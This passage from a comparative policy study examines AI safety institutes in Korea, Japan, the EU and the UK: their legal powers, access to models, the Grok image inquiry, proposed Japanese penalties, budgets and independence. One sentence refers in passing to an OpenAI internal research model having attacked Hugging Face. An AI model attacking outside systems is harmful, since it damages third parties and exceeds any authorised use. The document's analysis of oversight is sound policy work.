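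Joint tests like these suit a small institute. KAISI can contribute knowledge of Korean that British and American testers lack, and it learns methods it would otherwise have to develop alone. The tests do not solve its access problem, because participants mostly test models that are already available.

The institute's main formal link with companies is a consortium of outside organisations. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) describes how KAISI translated the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, and added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members. Sharing examples for a report is useful cooperation, but it involves much less than giving the institute an unreleased model. KAISI is not publicly known to have an agreement with any developer that guarantees early access.

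Much of KAISI's other work is advisory. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* lists policy research, a safety consulting service, responses to national security risks and assessments of the technology's impact. The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. For the third one, its staff analysed which words were most central in three months of news about AI safety, and experts then outlined possible futures. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) reports that "regulation" was the most central word. This method tracks news coverage, which may or may not reflect emerging risks.

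The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, wants it to do more for the public directly. In an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary in November, he said that people need somewhere to take the new worries AI brings them (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). This is a sensible aim for a government promoting AI throughout society, but it would pull a small institute further from testing the most capable models unless the government adds staff.

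Private testers may take on some of the routine work. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) describes visits to KAISI and to Selectstar, a Korean company that looks for weaknesses in the AI services businesses use. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for such tests. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether their newest model could help a terrorist, so public money is better spent on those.

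### Too much power, or too little protection

Businesses have objected mostly to the ministry's power to investigate. When the bill was before parliament's judiciary committee, Park Jun-tae of the conservative People Power Party complained that the original bills had not contained this power, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Companies later warned that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The government answered that it might add exceptions through the Decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

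The start-ups' concern is reasonable, even though the fines are small. An investigation takes up the time of a few key employees and may scare off investors, even if the ministry finds no breach. A complaint is enough to justify one, so a competitor could cause trouble with little effort. But a law that required companies to manage risks would achieve little if nobody had the power to check. The better remedy is to screen complaints and keep investigations short, and for now the grace period protects start-ups from nearly all investigations.

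A broader worry is how much one ministry decides. It writes the detailed rules, judges which systems they cover, investigates and imposes the fines, while also promoting the industry. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a critique written for an American technology policy institute, 김 and 오마르 (2025) praise the Act's plans for data, talent and industrial clusters but argue that its regulatory provisions could undermine them. They think computing thresholds and reporting duties create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

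A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger. The alternative is to let officials decide case by case which systems are dangerous, which companies tend to dislike even more. The Decree has some of the drawbacks of both approaches. Its threshold excludes dangerous models that took less computation, and its other two conditions are so vague that a company above the threshold may not know whether the duties apply.

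Civil society groups think the Act protects too few people. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* describes criticism that the definition of high-impact AI is too narrow. The Act names ten fields and lets the government add others by decree, but the draft Decree added none. Critics said that AI used for surveillance, for example, would escape the rules. They also objected to the delay in penalties.

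The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation", and it can extend the list later without going back to parliament. Starting with a short list is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes every few months, but it works only if the government adds to the list when problems appear. While investigations are suspended, the ministry will learn less about those problems, and people who have already suffered harm that doesn't count as "serious" will have to wait for help.

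### Attempts to change the Act in 2026

Within months, Korean members of parliament began trying to amend the Act. They introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would ease burdens on business, for example by exempting simple photo editing from the rules on labelling AI content. Others would extend protection to workers managed by AI, or make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents can do.

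The most important bill for testing, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and his co-sponsors, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. It would cover such models even below the computing threshold, much as the Commission's power to designate models does in the EU. Its value for testers would depend on what "manage" includes. Requiring developers to submit designated models to KAISI would give the institute its first legal route to early access, while requiring only more reports to the ministry would leave KAISI's access roughly unchanged.

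The ministry is preparing its own reform. It set up a working group with academics, companies and civil society in March, and by September a drafting team was turning the group's discussions into legal text (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*). The group is also looking at agents and at AI that controls machines. BSA, which takes part in the group, wants the ministry to delay the Article 32 notice until the group finishes. This would spare companies from preparing twice, but it would also leave the Act's main safety duty without detailed rules for longer. The Act also changes so often that there may never be a perfect time to issue the notice.

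In November the presidential council on AI strategy decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports an exception for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover and which will get separate legislation. Any new powers to test commercial models would therefore most likely come through an amendment to the Act. As of August, the ministry had not said whether it wanted a pre-release testing system. Without one, KAISI will continue to depend on what developers choose to share.

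## Japan's AI Promotion Act and its safety institute

Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly sets out duties for the government. Businesses must cooperate with official AI policy but face no penalty if they don't, and the Act does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). In November 2026, after some companies declined to cooperate with official inquiries, the government proposed adding penalties and writing a larger role for the institute into the law.

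### A law addressed mainly to the government

The Act has the form of what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, although its title doesn't use the term. A basic law sets principles for a policy field, divides responsibility among public bodies and usually requires the government to write a plan. Any penalties normally come from other statutes. For example, the Basic Act on Cybersecurity contains principles and created a strategy headquarters, while the Penal Code and a separate act on unauthorised access deal with hackers, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

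The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles. The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to promote AI research and use in order to improve people's lives and develop the economy. The word "safety" does not appear in the text. The closest provision is a principle in Article 3 that transparency and other measures are necessary because misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

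Article 4 makes the national government responsible for designing and carrying out AI policy, and for using AI in its own offices. Later articles require it to promote research, open computing facilities and datasets to researchers and businesses, train specialists, teach the public about AI and take part in writing international norms. It must also issue guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. The AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all the other ministers, adopted such guidelines in December 2025 to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved with AI.

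These are legal duties, but they would be very hard to enforce in court. The Act sets no budget and no standard of success, so almost any AI policy would satisfy it. It also treats all AI alike. Its definition covers any technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and unlike the EU and Korean laws, it has no separate category for the most capable models.

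### What businesses must do

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business, so OpenAI has the same duties as a hotel that takes bookings through a chatbot. A business "is to endeavor to enhance the efficiency" of its work and help new industries emerge by actively using AI. It also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and by local governments.

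Japanese laws often impose a duty to endeavour, which a company would breach only by making no effort at all. The duty in this Act is to try to use more AI, and it has little to do with using AI cautiously.

The duty to cooperate is stronger. Businesses "must" cooperate, whereas universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor" to do so under Article 6, and Article 8 uses similarly mild language for citizens. A company that refuses is therefore arguably breaking the law, but no article attaches a fine, an order or any other consequence to the refusal.

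It is also unclear what cooperation involves, because Article 7 does not mention documents, deadlines or access to models. A company might say it had cooperated by sending someone to a meeting, while officials had hoped for its internal test results. The Act does not require any developer to assess a model's risks, test it or report a serious incident, all of which the EU requires for models with systemic risk.

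### Article 16, step by step

Article 16, headed "Research and Study", is the closest the Act comes to a power of investigation. Under it, the government collects information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. It also analyses cases in which someone has infringed citizens' rights and interests by developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or with inappropriate methods, and considers how to respond to such cases. Based on the results, it gives companies and others guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures".

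That last phrase is worded broadly, but it does not let officials give a company a binding order or punish it. Under Japanese administrative law, they need a specific statutory power to do either. They could probably use the phrase to justify a public warning, but they could not use it to take a model off the market.

Article 16 also doesn't give officials the usual powers of investigators. The European Commission can demand documents from a model provider under threat of a fine, and Korean officials can enter a company's offices. Japanese officials can only ask a company for information, which it "must" provide in the weak sense of Article 7.

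The part of Article 16 about harm refers to cases where AI has already infringed someone's rights. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon has infringed nobody's rights until the terrorist uses it. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 about the government's review of the Act, reports that one expert adviser asked whether officials could request reports when they only feared an infringement. Officials can probably ask about dangerous abilities anyway, because they may collect information on AI "trends" without waiting for any harm, but the wording about harm would give a company that wanted to refuse a slightly better excuse.

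### Where J-AISI's role comes from

Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set up J-AISI in February 2024, more than a year before parliament passed the Act. The Act assigns the tasks in Article 16 to "the national government" and never mentions the institute.

J-AISI's present role comes from ministerial instructions and the AI Basic Plan. Article 18 requires the government to have such a plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the plan provides for fundamentally strengthening the institute, which includes roughly doubling its staff, evaluating AI models technically and learning more about the risks they pose.

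J-AISI is therefore embedded in Japanese statute only in a loose sense. The Act requires a plan and the plan gives the institute work, but a plan that left the institute out would also comply with the Act. The cabinet can change the plan without parliament's approval. KAISI is a little more secure because the Korean Act at least names it.

The difference may not matter much from day to day. The whole cabinet approved the plan, so a single ministry could not easily abandon J-AISI. But neither the Act nor the plan gives the institute any authority to invoke if a developer refuses to let it test a model.

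In its status report, J-AISI promises technical support for Article 16 investigations into subjects such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. It would advise the officials who deal with the company involved, much as KAISI can advise the Korean ministry.

### Why companies follow guidance they can ignore

Japanese officials have long relied on administrative guidance, in which an agency asks a company to do something without ordering it to. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, compliance is voluntary and officials may not treat a company badly for refusing. In 1985, before the Act, the Supreme Court ruled against Tokyo's government for withholding a building permit after the developer had clearly refused to follow guidance.

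Companies usually comply anyway. A Japanese bank or telephone company deals with the same ministry for decades over licences, subsidies, public contracts and the wording of new rules. Even if officials never retaliate, few managers want to risk losing the ministry's goodwill. Guidance can also be easy to follow, because officials often discuss it with the company beforehand and drop what the company could not accept.

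Concern for their reputation also encourages companies to comply. The Japanese press tends to treat guidance from a ministry as a rebuke, and customers may not care that it has no legal force. A company that ignores non-binding requests also gives the government a reason to ask parliament for a stricter law that would let it issue binding orders.

All of this works much less well on a foreign AI developer, which may need no licence from a Japanese ministry and have only a sales office in Tokyo. The information the government wants, such as how the developer trains and tests a model, may be among the developer's most valuable secrets. If the request and the refusal both stay private, the developer's reputation does not suffer.

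日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reports that a government working group acknowledged in November that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The group did not identify the companies or the inquiries. It may have had good reasons, such as a promise of confidentiality by officials, but this also spared the companies the embarrassment that is supposed to make guidance effective.

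### The Grok inquiry of January 2026

The best-known case involving the new Act concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. In early January 2026, governments and users around the world condemned Grok for producing undressed images of real women and children on request.

xAI responded in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, although people could still use the separate Grok app without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) adds that this applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. The company also blocked users in some places from generating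 images of people in revealing clothing where this was illegal, but didn't identify the places.

Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said publicly on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no response. She said the government would examine every option, including legal measures, if things did not improve (Kaneko, 2026, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, Reuters).

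The government asked X to take measures against the sexualised images and report its plan for doing so, according to a Kyodo story carried by Bernama (2026). Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office was also examining whether X's existing safeguards were effective enough.

Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement. In mid-January, officials were still gathering information under Article 16 about a case in which AI had infringed people's rights, and they had not publicly moved to the article's later steps, such as guidance. It is unclear whether or when X answered them, or whether the government later issued guidance.

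Japan probably had little influence on what xAI did. The company announced its main change two days before Onoda spoke. The Cabinet Office may have contacted X privately before then, but by that time X had more pressing problems elsewhere. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, which the Japanese government has no power to do under the Act, and Britain and Canada were investigating. Japan did have some commercial leverage, since tens of millions of people there reportedly use X.

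In a report carried by GDN Online, Reuters could not establish how far the change had prevented such images, if at all. A public testing body can answer this kind of question without anybody's permission. J-AISI could have opened accounts, tried a few hundred requests from a Japanese address and published how many succeeded. It is not publicly known to have done so, and its promise to support Article 16 investigations came in a report dated two months later.

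That same year, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that X and four other companies, including Google and Meta, had broken the Information Distribution Platform Act, which requires large platforms to publish a yearly account of what they do about harmful posts. The ministry demanded reports from several platforms on 4 June and announced on 24 July that the five companies had left out some or all of the required information. Its *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) gave all five until 31 August to correct and republish what they could. X and Google also had to submit an improvement plan in Japanese by that date, then report their progress regularly until April 2027.

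A platform that ignores such a recommendation without good reason can receive an order, and disobeying the order is an offence. The law had not made X comply in the first place, but within about seven weeks the ministry went from asking questions to publishing findings against named companies, with a date for each next step. There is no comparable public record of the Cabinet Office's exchange with X over Grok. But the platform law covers how companies handle posts, not how they build their AI, so J-AISI could not use it to get access to a model.

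### J-AISI's guides, tools and joint tests

J-AISI has spent most of its effort helping businesses test their own AI. Its definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so much of this work has little to do with the dangerous abilities that UK AISI measures.

The institute's work centres on two guides, both published in 2024 and revised in March 2025. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* explains what a developer or provider should check, and the revised version covers AI that handles images or sound as well as text. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to attack a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. For the revision, the institute added detailed procedures and reports based on work with a prototype system.

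Companies found the guides hard to apply because they had to turn general advice into specific test questions and datasets, which took expertise and much trial and error. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released a free test tool with its source code and data. Companies can run it as it is or adapt it to their own products. About ten companies joined a task force the following month to identify what the tool lacked, and the institute planned to start improving it in the 2026 financial year.

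The institute has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a guidebook on data quality, an approach to handling AI incidents and guides for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations take part in its working group on practical uses, which covers areas such as robots and healthcare. Its staff help draft international standards. This work is useful to a country that wants its companies to adopt AI, and the tool may lead some firms to do testing they would otherwise skip. But neither would help much in determining whether a new model can break into a power company's network.

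J-AISI's joint tests come closer to that. It helped lead the exercise that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, then took part in the one on AI agents. The participating institutes released reports on both in July 2025. In January 2026, J-AISI also took Japanese security companies to a red-teaming competition in Singapore so they could learn from testers in other countries.

The status report of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) contains no results from tests that the institute ran by itself, and names no commercial model that it tested this way. J-AISI says it will start to build an environment for evaluating other organisations' AI, which should eventually lead to tests of how people could misuse frontier models. It also notes that the British and American institutes evaluate models together with companies, and concludes that Japan needs to "explore cooperation" of its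 own.

That was in March 2026. By November, the government's working group was describing J-AISI as a body that carries out safety evaluations of AI models. It may have begun these evaluations since March, or it may be testing in confidence, as KAISI did for most of its evaluations. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or which models they cover.

The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with the AI developer Anthropic in October 2025, but the status report does not show whether this gives the institute access to models before release.

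### The case for promotion and the case against goodwill

The Cabinet Office explains on its page about the Act that Japan is behind in developing and using AI, and that many of its people worry about the risks. The government therefore wanted a law that would both encourage innovation and respond to those risks. A country trying to catch up has a good reason not to burden its few developers with duties designed for much larger American companies.

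Existing laws also cover much of what people fear from AI. Someone who uses AI to break into a computer, infringe copyright or mishandle personal data can already face legal consequences. And guidelines are easier to revise than statutes. Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and had updated them twice by March 2026.

Voluntary disclosure has had some success, too. Japan led the G7 countries in creating the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers of advanced AI can answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks. By March 2026, 25 organisations had published their answers, nine of them Japanese companies. But the organisations choose what to disclose, and government testers have no right to check the answers.

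This argument is most convincing for ordinary uses of AI, where a mistake usually does limited harm and some existing law applies. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because foreign companies develop most of them and exempting those companies from safety duties does little for Japanese industry. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, made a related point when it warned the working group that rules that fail to reach foreign services put the burden on domestic companies.

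Critics object that the Act leaves safety to the goodwill of the companies that create the risk. By the autumn of 2026, some of the government's advisers were raising similar concerns. 日本時事新聞 reports from the minutes of the working group's first meeting, which do not name the speakers. One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that the time might have come to require some disclosures by law. Another pointed out that laws on particular industries mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover companies while they develop and experiment with models.

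Even Anthropic, an AI developer, agreed in part. Its Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic already does much of this for other governments and may not mind if its rivals have to do the same, but that possible motive does not make its argument wrong.

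The group's members also warned against treating every problem that involves AI as a matter for AI law, and said companies might hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. These are fair concerns about a broad statute, but they apply less to duties for a handful of developers that are well aware of how capable their models are.

### The plan to add penalties

A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act if necessary. The working group began the review on 28 October 2026, less than 14 months after the Act took full effect. Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers and two people from business. It heard from six AI companies on 11 November and had an outline of its conclusions a week later.

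| Subject | The Act in December 2026 | The working group's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | A duty on providers of highly capable AI services |
| Serious harm | No duty to report it | A duty to report it |
| Official questions | A general duty to cooperate, with no penalty | A duty to answer, with a penalty for refusal |
| Corrective steps | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, and orders backed by penalties |
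| J-AISI | Not mentioned | A larger role, not yet defined |

The group still thinks Japan should promote AI, and it rejected regulating AI development and use as such. It wants new duties only for risks that existing laws cannot handle. These are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

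The group calls the penalties "indirect" because a company would face one for failing to respond when the government asked for a report or told it to act, not simply for neglecting safety. 日本時事新聞's account is unclear about exactly what would trigger a penalty. In one passage the group links penalties to ignored recommendations, but in its list of provisions it links them to disobeyed orders, which would give companies one more warning.

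This resembles Korea's approach to risk assessments, but under the Japanese proposal, refusing to give officials information would itself lead to a penalty, which it does not in Korea. Such a penalty is the obvious remedy for companies that do not answer Article 16 inquiries.

The new duties would depend on how capable an AI service is and how much people use it in Japan. They would clearly cover foreign services that reached a certain level of use there. A company that only builds another developer's model into its product would probably not have the same duties as that developer. The group has not proposed a figure for how capable a service must be. A member argued at the first meeting that the amount of computation needed would fall over time, so the government should also measure what models can do. That could give J-AISI a significant job, because somebody would have to run the tests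 used to decide which models the law covers.

The proposal would not have helped with Grok, however. Sexualised images harm the people in them but hardly amount to a serious disruption of society, and the group wants existing laws and guidelines to keep handling such problems. The government could still only ask X for answers under Article 16.

The new duties apply to companies that provide AI as a service, so they may also not cover models in testing. If OpenAI's internal research model had attacked a Japanese company instead of Hugging Face, OpenAI might have argued, as it could in Europe, that it was not providing the model to anyone. Google asked the group to avoid any duties that apply before a company releases its AI, and to limit incident reports mainly to serious damage that has actually occurred in Japan.

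The most important gap for testers is that the outline provides for reports, recommendations and orders, but not for government evaluators to examine a model. The "larger role" for J-AISI could include such examinations, or it could mean more guides and advice to ministries. Anthropic has asked for a system in which several countries accept the same evaluation and report. This would save a small institute a lot of work, but J-AISI would then depend on tests that it had not designed and might not be able to repeat.

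On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill along these lines. It would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, but the outline gave no date for this. It also didn't give the size of the penalties, which will matter a good deal, as Korea's small fines suggest. If the final text defines a role for J-AISI, it will probably be the first act of parliament to mention the institute.

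## Who the three bodies answer to and what they can afford

If Japan's parliament writes a role for J-AISI into law, the institute's place in government will be more secure, but it will not necessarily be more independent. The EU and Korean laws already name their testing bodies, yet neither protects the body's head from removal, guarantees its budget or lets it publish without approval. The EU does have detailed rules to keep outside experts independent of AI companies, which the Korean and Japanese AI laws lack. UK AISI, which has no statute, is the best-staffed of the bodies compared here.

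### Hosts, heads and budgets

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and is not a separate legal entity. The Commission appoints the Office's head and can move that person to another post. The European Parliament and the member states agree the EU's annual budget, but the Commission decides how many of its officials to assign to the Office.

KAISI is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. This puts an extra layer between the testers and the minister. It should also help KAISI publish scientific papers, since research institutes routinely do so. But KAISI depends on government money, and the AI Basic Act has no provisions protecting its director, who presumably answers to ETRI's president.

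J-AISI has the most complicated arrangement. A council of 12 ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, sets policy for the institute, according to a presentation by J-AISI (2026). A steering committee under the institute's director oversees its projects. The secretariat is in IPA, a government information technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. No statute specifies who appoints the director or who can remove her.

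In its status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for one J-AISI project, shows the Cabinet Office transferring funds to METI, which passes them to IPA as a grant. IPA then pays private contractors. Several organisations could therefore delay a project, but it would also be hard for one minister to take over the institute quietly.

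UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers could close it without asking parliament. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and moved its focus towards crime and national security.

| Body | Legal form | Host | Who controls the head's job | Who controls the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission | DG CNECT | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget |
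| KAISI | Unit of a research institute, with its tasks in the AI Basic Act | ETRI, under the science ministry | Presumably ETRI's president | Mainly the science ministry, through ETRI |
| J-AISI | Joint body of ministries and public organisations, with no statute | IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency | No statutory rule | The Cabinet Office and METI, through IPA |
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry, with no statute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department | The department |

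Neither UK AISI nor any of the three bodies has a statutory right to publish its findings without approval. UK AISI still publishes far more about the most capable models than KAISI or J-AISI does. So far, the attitude of ministers and the quality of the work seem to have mattered more than legal form.

### Testing and promoting AI under one roof

All four bodies also have a parent that promotes AI. The British department tries to attract AI investment. The Commission funds European AI and encourages companies to use it, and J-AISI's status report notes that a single team there handles both the law and the promotion. In Korea, the science ministry enforces an Act that lawmakers describe as 80 to 90 percent promotion (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). In March 2026 the ministry announced plans to invest 8.6 trillion won (about $5.7 billion) in research on strategic technologies.

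Japan's budget shows how unequal the two aims can be. Of the ¥502.7 billion for AI in the 2026 financial year, ¥455.9 billion is for development, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. METI is spending ¥387.3 billion of that on one foundation model, a large model on which companies can build products. A consortium led by SoftBank will develop it and could receive up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). The first year's payment is 44 times the largest sum the government has publicly set aside for strengthening J-AISI.

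Suppose J-AISI tested the SoftBank model and found that it gave useful help to someone planning a chemical attack. METI would be responsible for both the subsidy and the agency that houses the testers. Its officials would probably want to know about the problem, because they would not want to fund a disaster, but they would have much less reason to want the public to know, especially if further funding depended on good progress.

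J-AISI's official purpose adds to the difficulty. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), slides from Japan's Cabinet Office on strengthening the institute, calls it a public third-party body that checks AI from an expert and neutral position. The slides also say it exists to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. METI's project plan gives higher private investment in AI as the intended result of J-AISI's new guides and benchmarks.

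A decent argument for combining the two is that people are more willing to use AI if they trust the tests, and an institute that passed every model would soon lose that trust. This gives the government a reason to want credible testing in general, but it does much less to protect a particular finding that could embarrass an investor.

Japan's agreement with Anthropic shows how the roles can mix. J-AISI signed a memorandum with the company in October 2025 that covers shared methods, joint tools and exchanges of views, according to the Cabinet Office's slides. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. She thanked Anthropic for cooperating with the institute and on the government's own use of AI, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. None of this is improper, but a J-AISI report criticising Anthropic's next model would be awkward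 for a government that is also the company's customer and wants more investment from it.

### Staff and money

The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request for information in August. J-AISI's status report lists about 60 staff for the AI Office, but that figure probably covers a wider group.

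Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the 36 people in the evaluation unit, although supervision also needs lawyers and investigators, who may work elsewhere in the Office. The figure is only one group's estimate, but 36 people would probably struggle to run several deep evaluations at once, particularly if a company disputed each step. Christoph adds that the Commission had a larger staff, with years of experience in competition cases, when it began enforcing its law on online platforms.

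Japan has the most ambitious plans for growth. In December 2025, Takaichi told two ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain, according to Cabinet Office slides from April 2026. J-AISI had 31 people that month, some of whom also worked at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The roadmap in the same slides sets targets of 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year, but no date for reaching 200. By April 2026, UK AISI was already aiming for 300.

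| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation unit | 36 (July 2026) | Part of the Commission's wider budget |
| KAISI | About 30 planned when it opened (November 2024) | Part of ETRI's wider budget |
| J-AISI | 31, including shared staff (April 2026) | ¥8.8 billion, about $55 million, in the supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year |
| UK AISI | More than 200, including about 90 specialists (September 2025) | About $80 million a year (November 2026) |

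The figure for KAISI is the least reliable because it comes from an old plan rather than a count. If the institute is still about that size, its 42 evaluations by August 2026 are a respectable number, but few of them can have been very thorough.

J-AISI now has more money than it can easily spend on staff. The ¥8.8 billion was up from ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget, though some of it pays another institute to study robot safety. Supplementary money is a poor basis for permanent jobs because the government may not repeat it. J-AISI also says limits on public-sector pay make it hard to compete for AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

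The governing party's digital policy group has asked the government to let J-AISI pay more than the civil service does and to give it a stable annual grant. It also wants the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute, which would require a change in the law. The Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Three would do administration, five would mainly write guidelines for particular industries, and three would work on security. Few of the 13 would spend most of their time testing models, and J-AISI is recruiting researchers separately for that work.

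The Cabinet Office acknowledges in its slides that J-AISI, after years of thin funding, could not build evaluation tools or test models by itself, so it mostly wrote guides for companies. Contractors, including the technology company NEC, did most of the work even on its free test tool. That was a sensible way for a small team to get a tool quickly, but NEC also sells AI, so the institute needs enough expertise of its own to check its contractors' work.

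With a larger budget, UK AISI has recruited professors and people from Google and OpenAI, and it gets priority access to computing power. A former OpenAI engineer knows where to look for problems in an OpenAI model, but may also have friends at the company or hope to return there on a much higher salary.

### Independence from the companies

A tester that doesn't need a company's permission for access may still employ the company's former staff or hire contractors who also work for the company. The EU has written rules about contractors because the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out its evaluations.

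Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires it to check, before appointing an expert, whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI provider. The Commission must also consider any contracts from at least the previous 12 months between the expert and the provider under evaluation or any other provider. Including other providers makes sense, since an expert paid by Google might have a reason to be hard on OpenAI. The Commission must also take into account the expert's earlier work for it, perhaps because an expert who relies on repeat appointments may tell the Commission what it wants to hear.

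These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies anyone. A stricter rule could leave the Commission with almost nobody to appoint. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Testing firms usually gain their experience by testing the leading companies' models under access and confidentiality agreements. If every such agreement ruled out a firm for a year, the Commission would lose many qualified evaluators.

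Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can object by sending "reasoned observations", but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert over an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard is probably wise, since a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. The Commission can also end an appointment if the expert's circumstances change or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

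The Commission can find experts through an open call, a standing list or ordinary public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, whom the Commission selects for their knowledge of AI and their independence from AI providers, while seeking a fair balance of gender and geography. On paper, they are the most independent people in the EU system. The AI Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone in their panel work and requires them to make their interests public.

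The AI Office also has a post for a lead scientific adviser, who is meant to keep its evaluations scientifically sound. The adviser works inside the Office and can presumably influence a test while staff are still designing it, which most of the panel cannot do. But the adviser is Commission staff and, unlike the panel, has no separate legal power to issue an alert.

The Office is also preparing rules for the evaluators that companies hire to meet their own duties. It plans to score these evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. The Office chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so it may later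 score some of them under the system they helped to shape. That is hard to avoid in so small a field, but it is a good reason for the Office to publish the criteria and the scores.

The Korean and Japanese AI laws contain no such tests. General rules on conflicts of interest in public bodies presumably cover KAISI's staff, but were not written with AI evaluators in mind. Kakao, for example, had worked on a benchmark with one of the evaluators of its model. The joint evaluation may still have been fair, but the AI Basic Act contains no standard by which an outsider could judge that.

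J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. The institute is preparing to evaluate products from companies that sell AI to firms like Sompo. However, an insurer isn't an AI developer, and there is no sign that her other job has affected the institute's work. It may help, because she knows how a large company uses AI. The EU would have to consider links of this kind if they connected an outside expert to an AI provider, while Japan's AI law leaves them to general rules and good sense.

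### Who could shelve a finding

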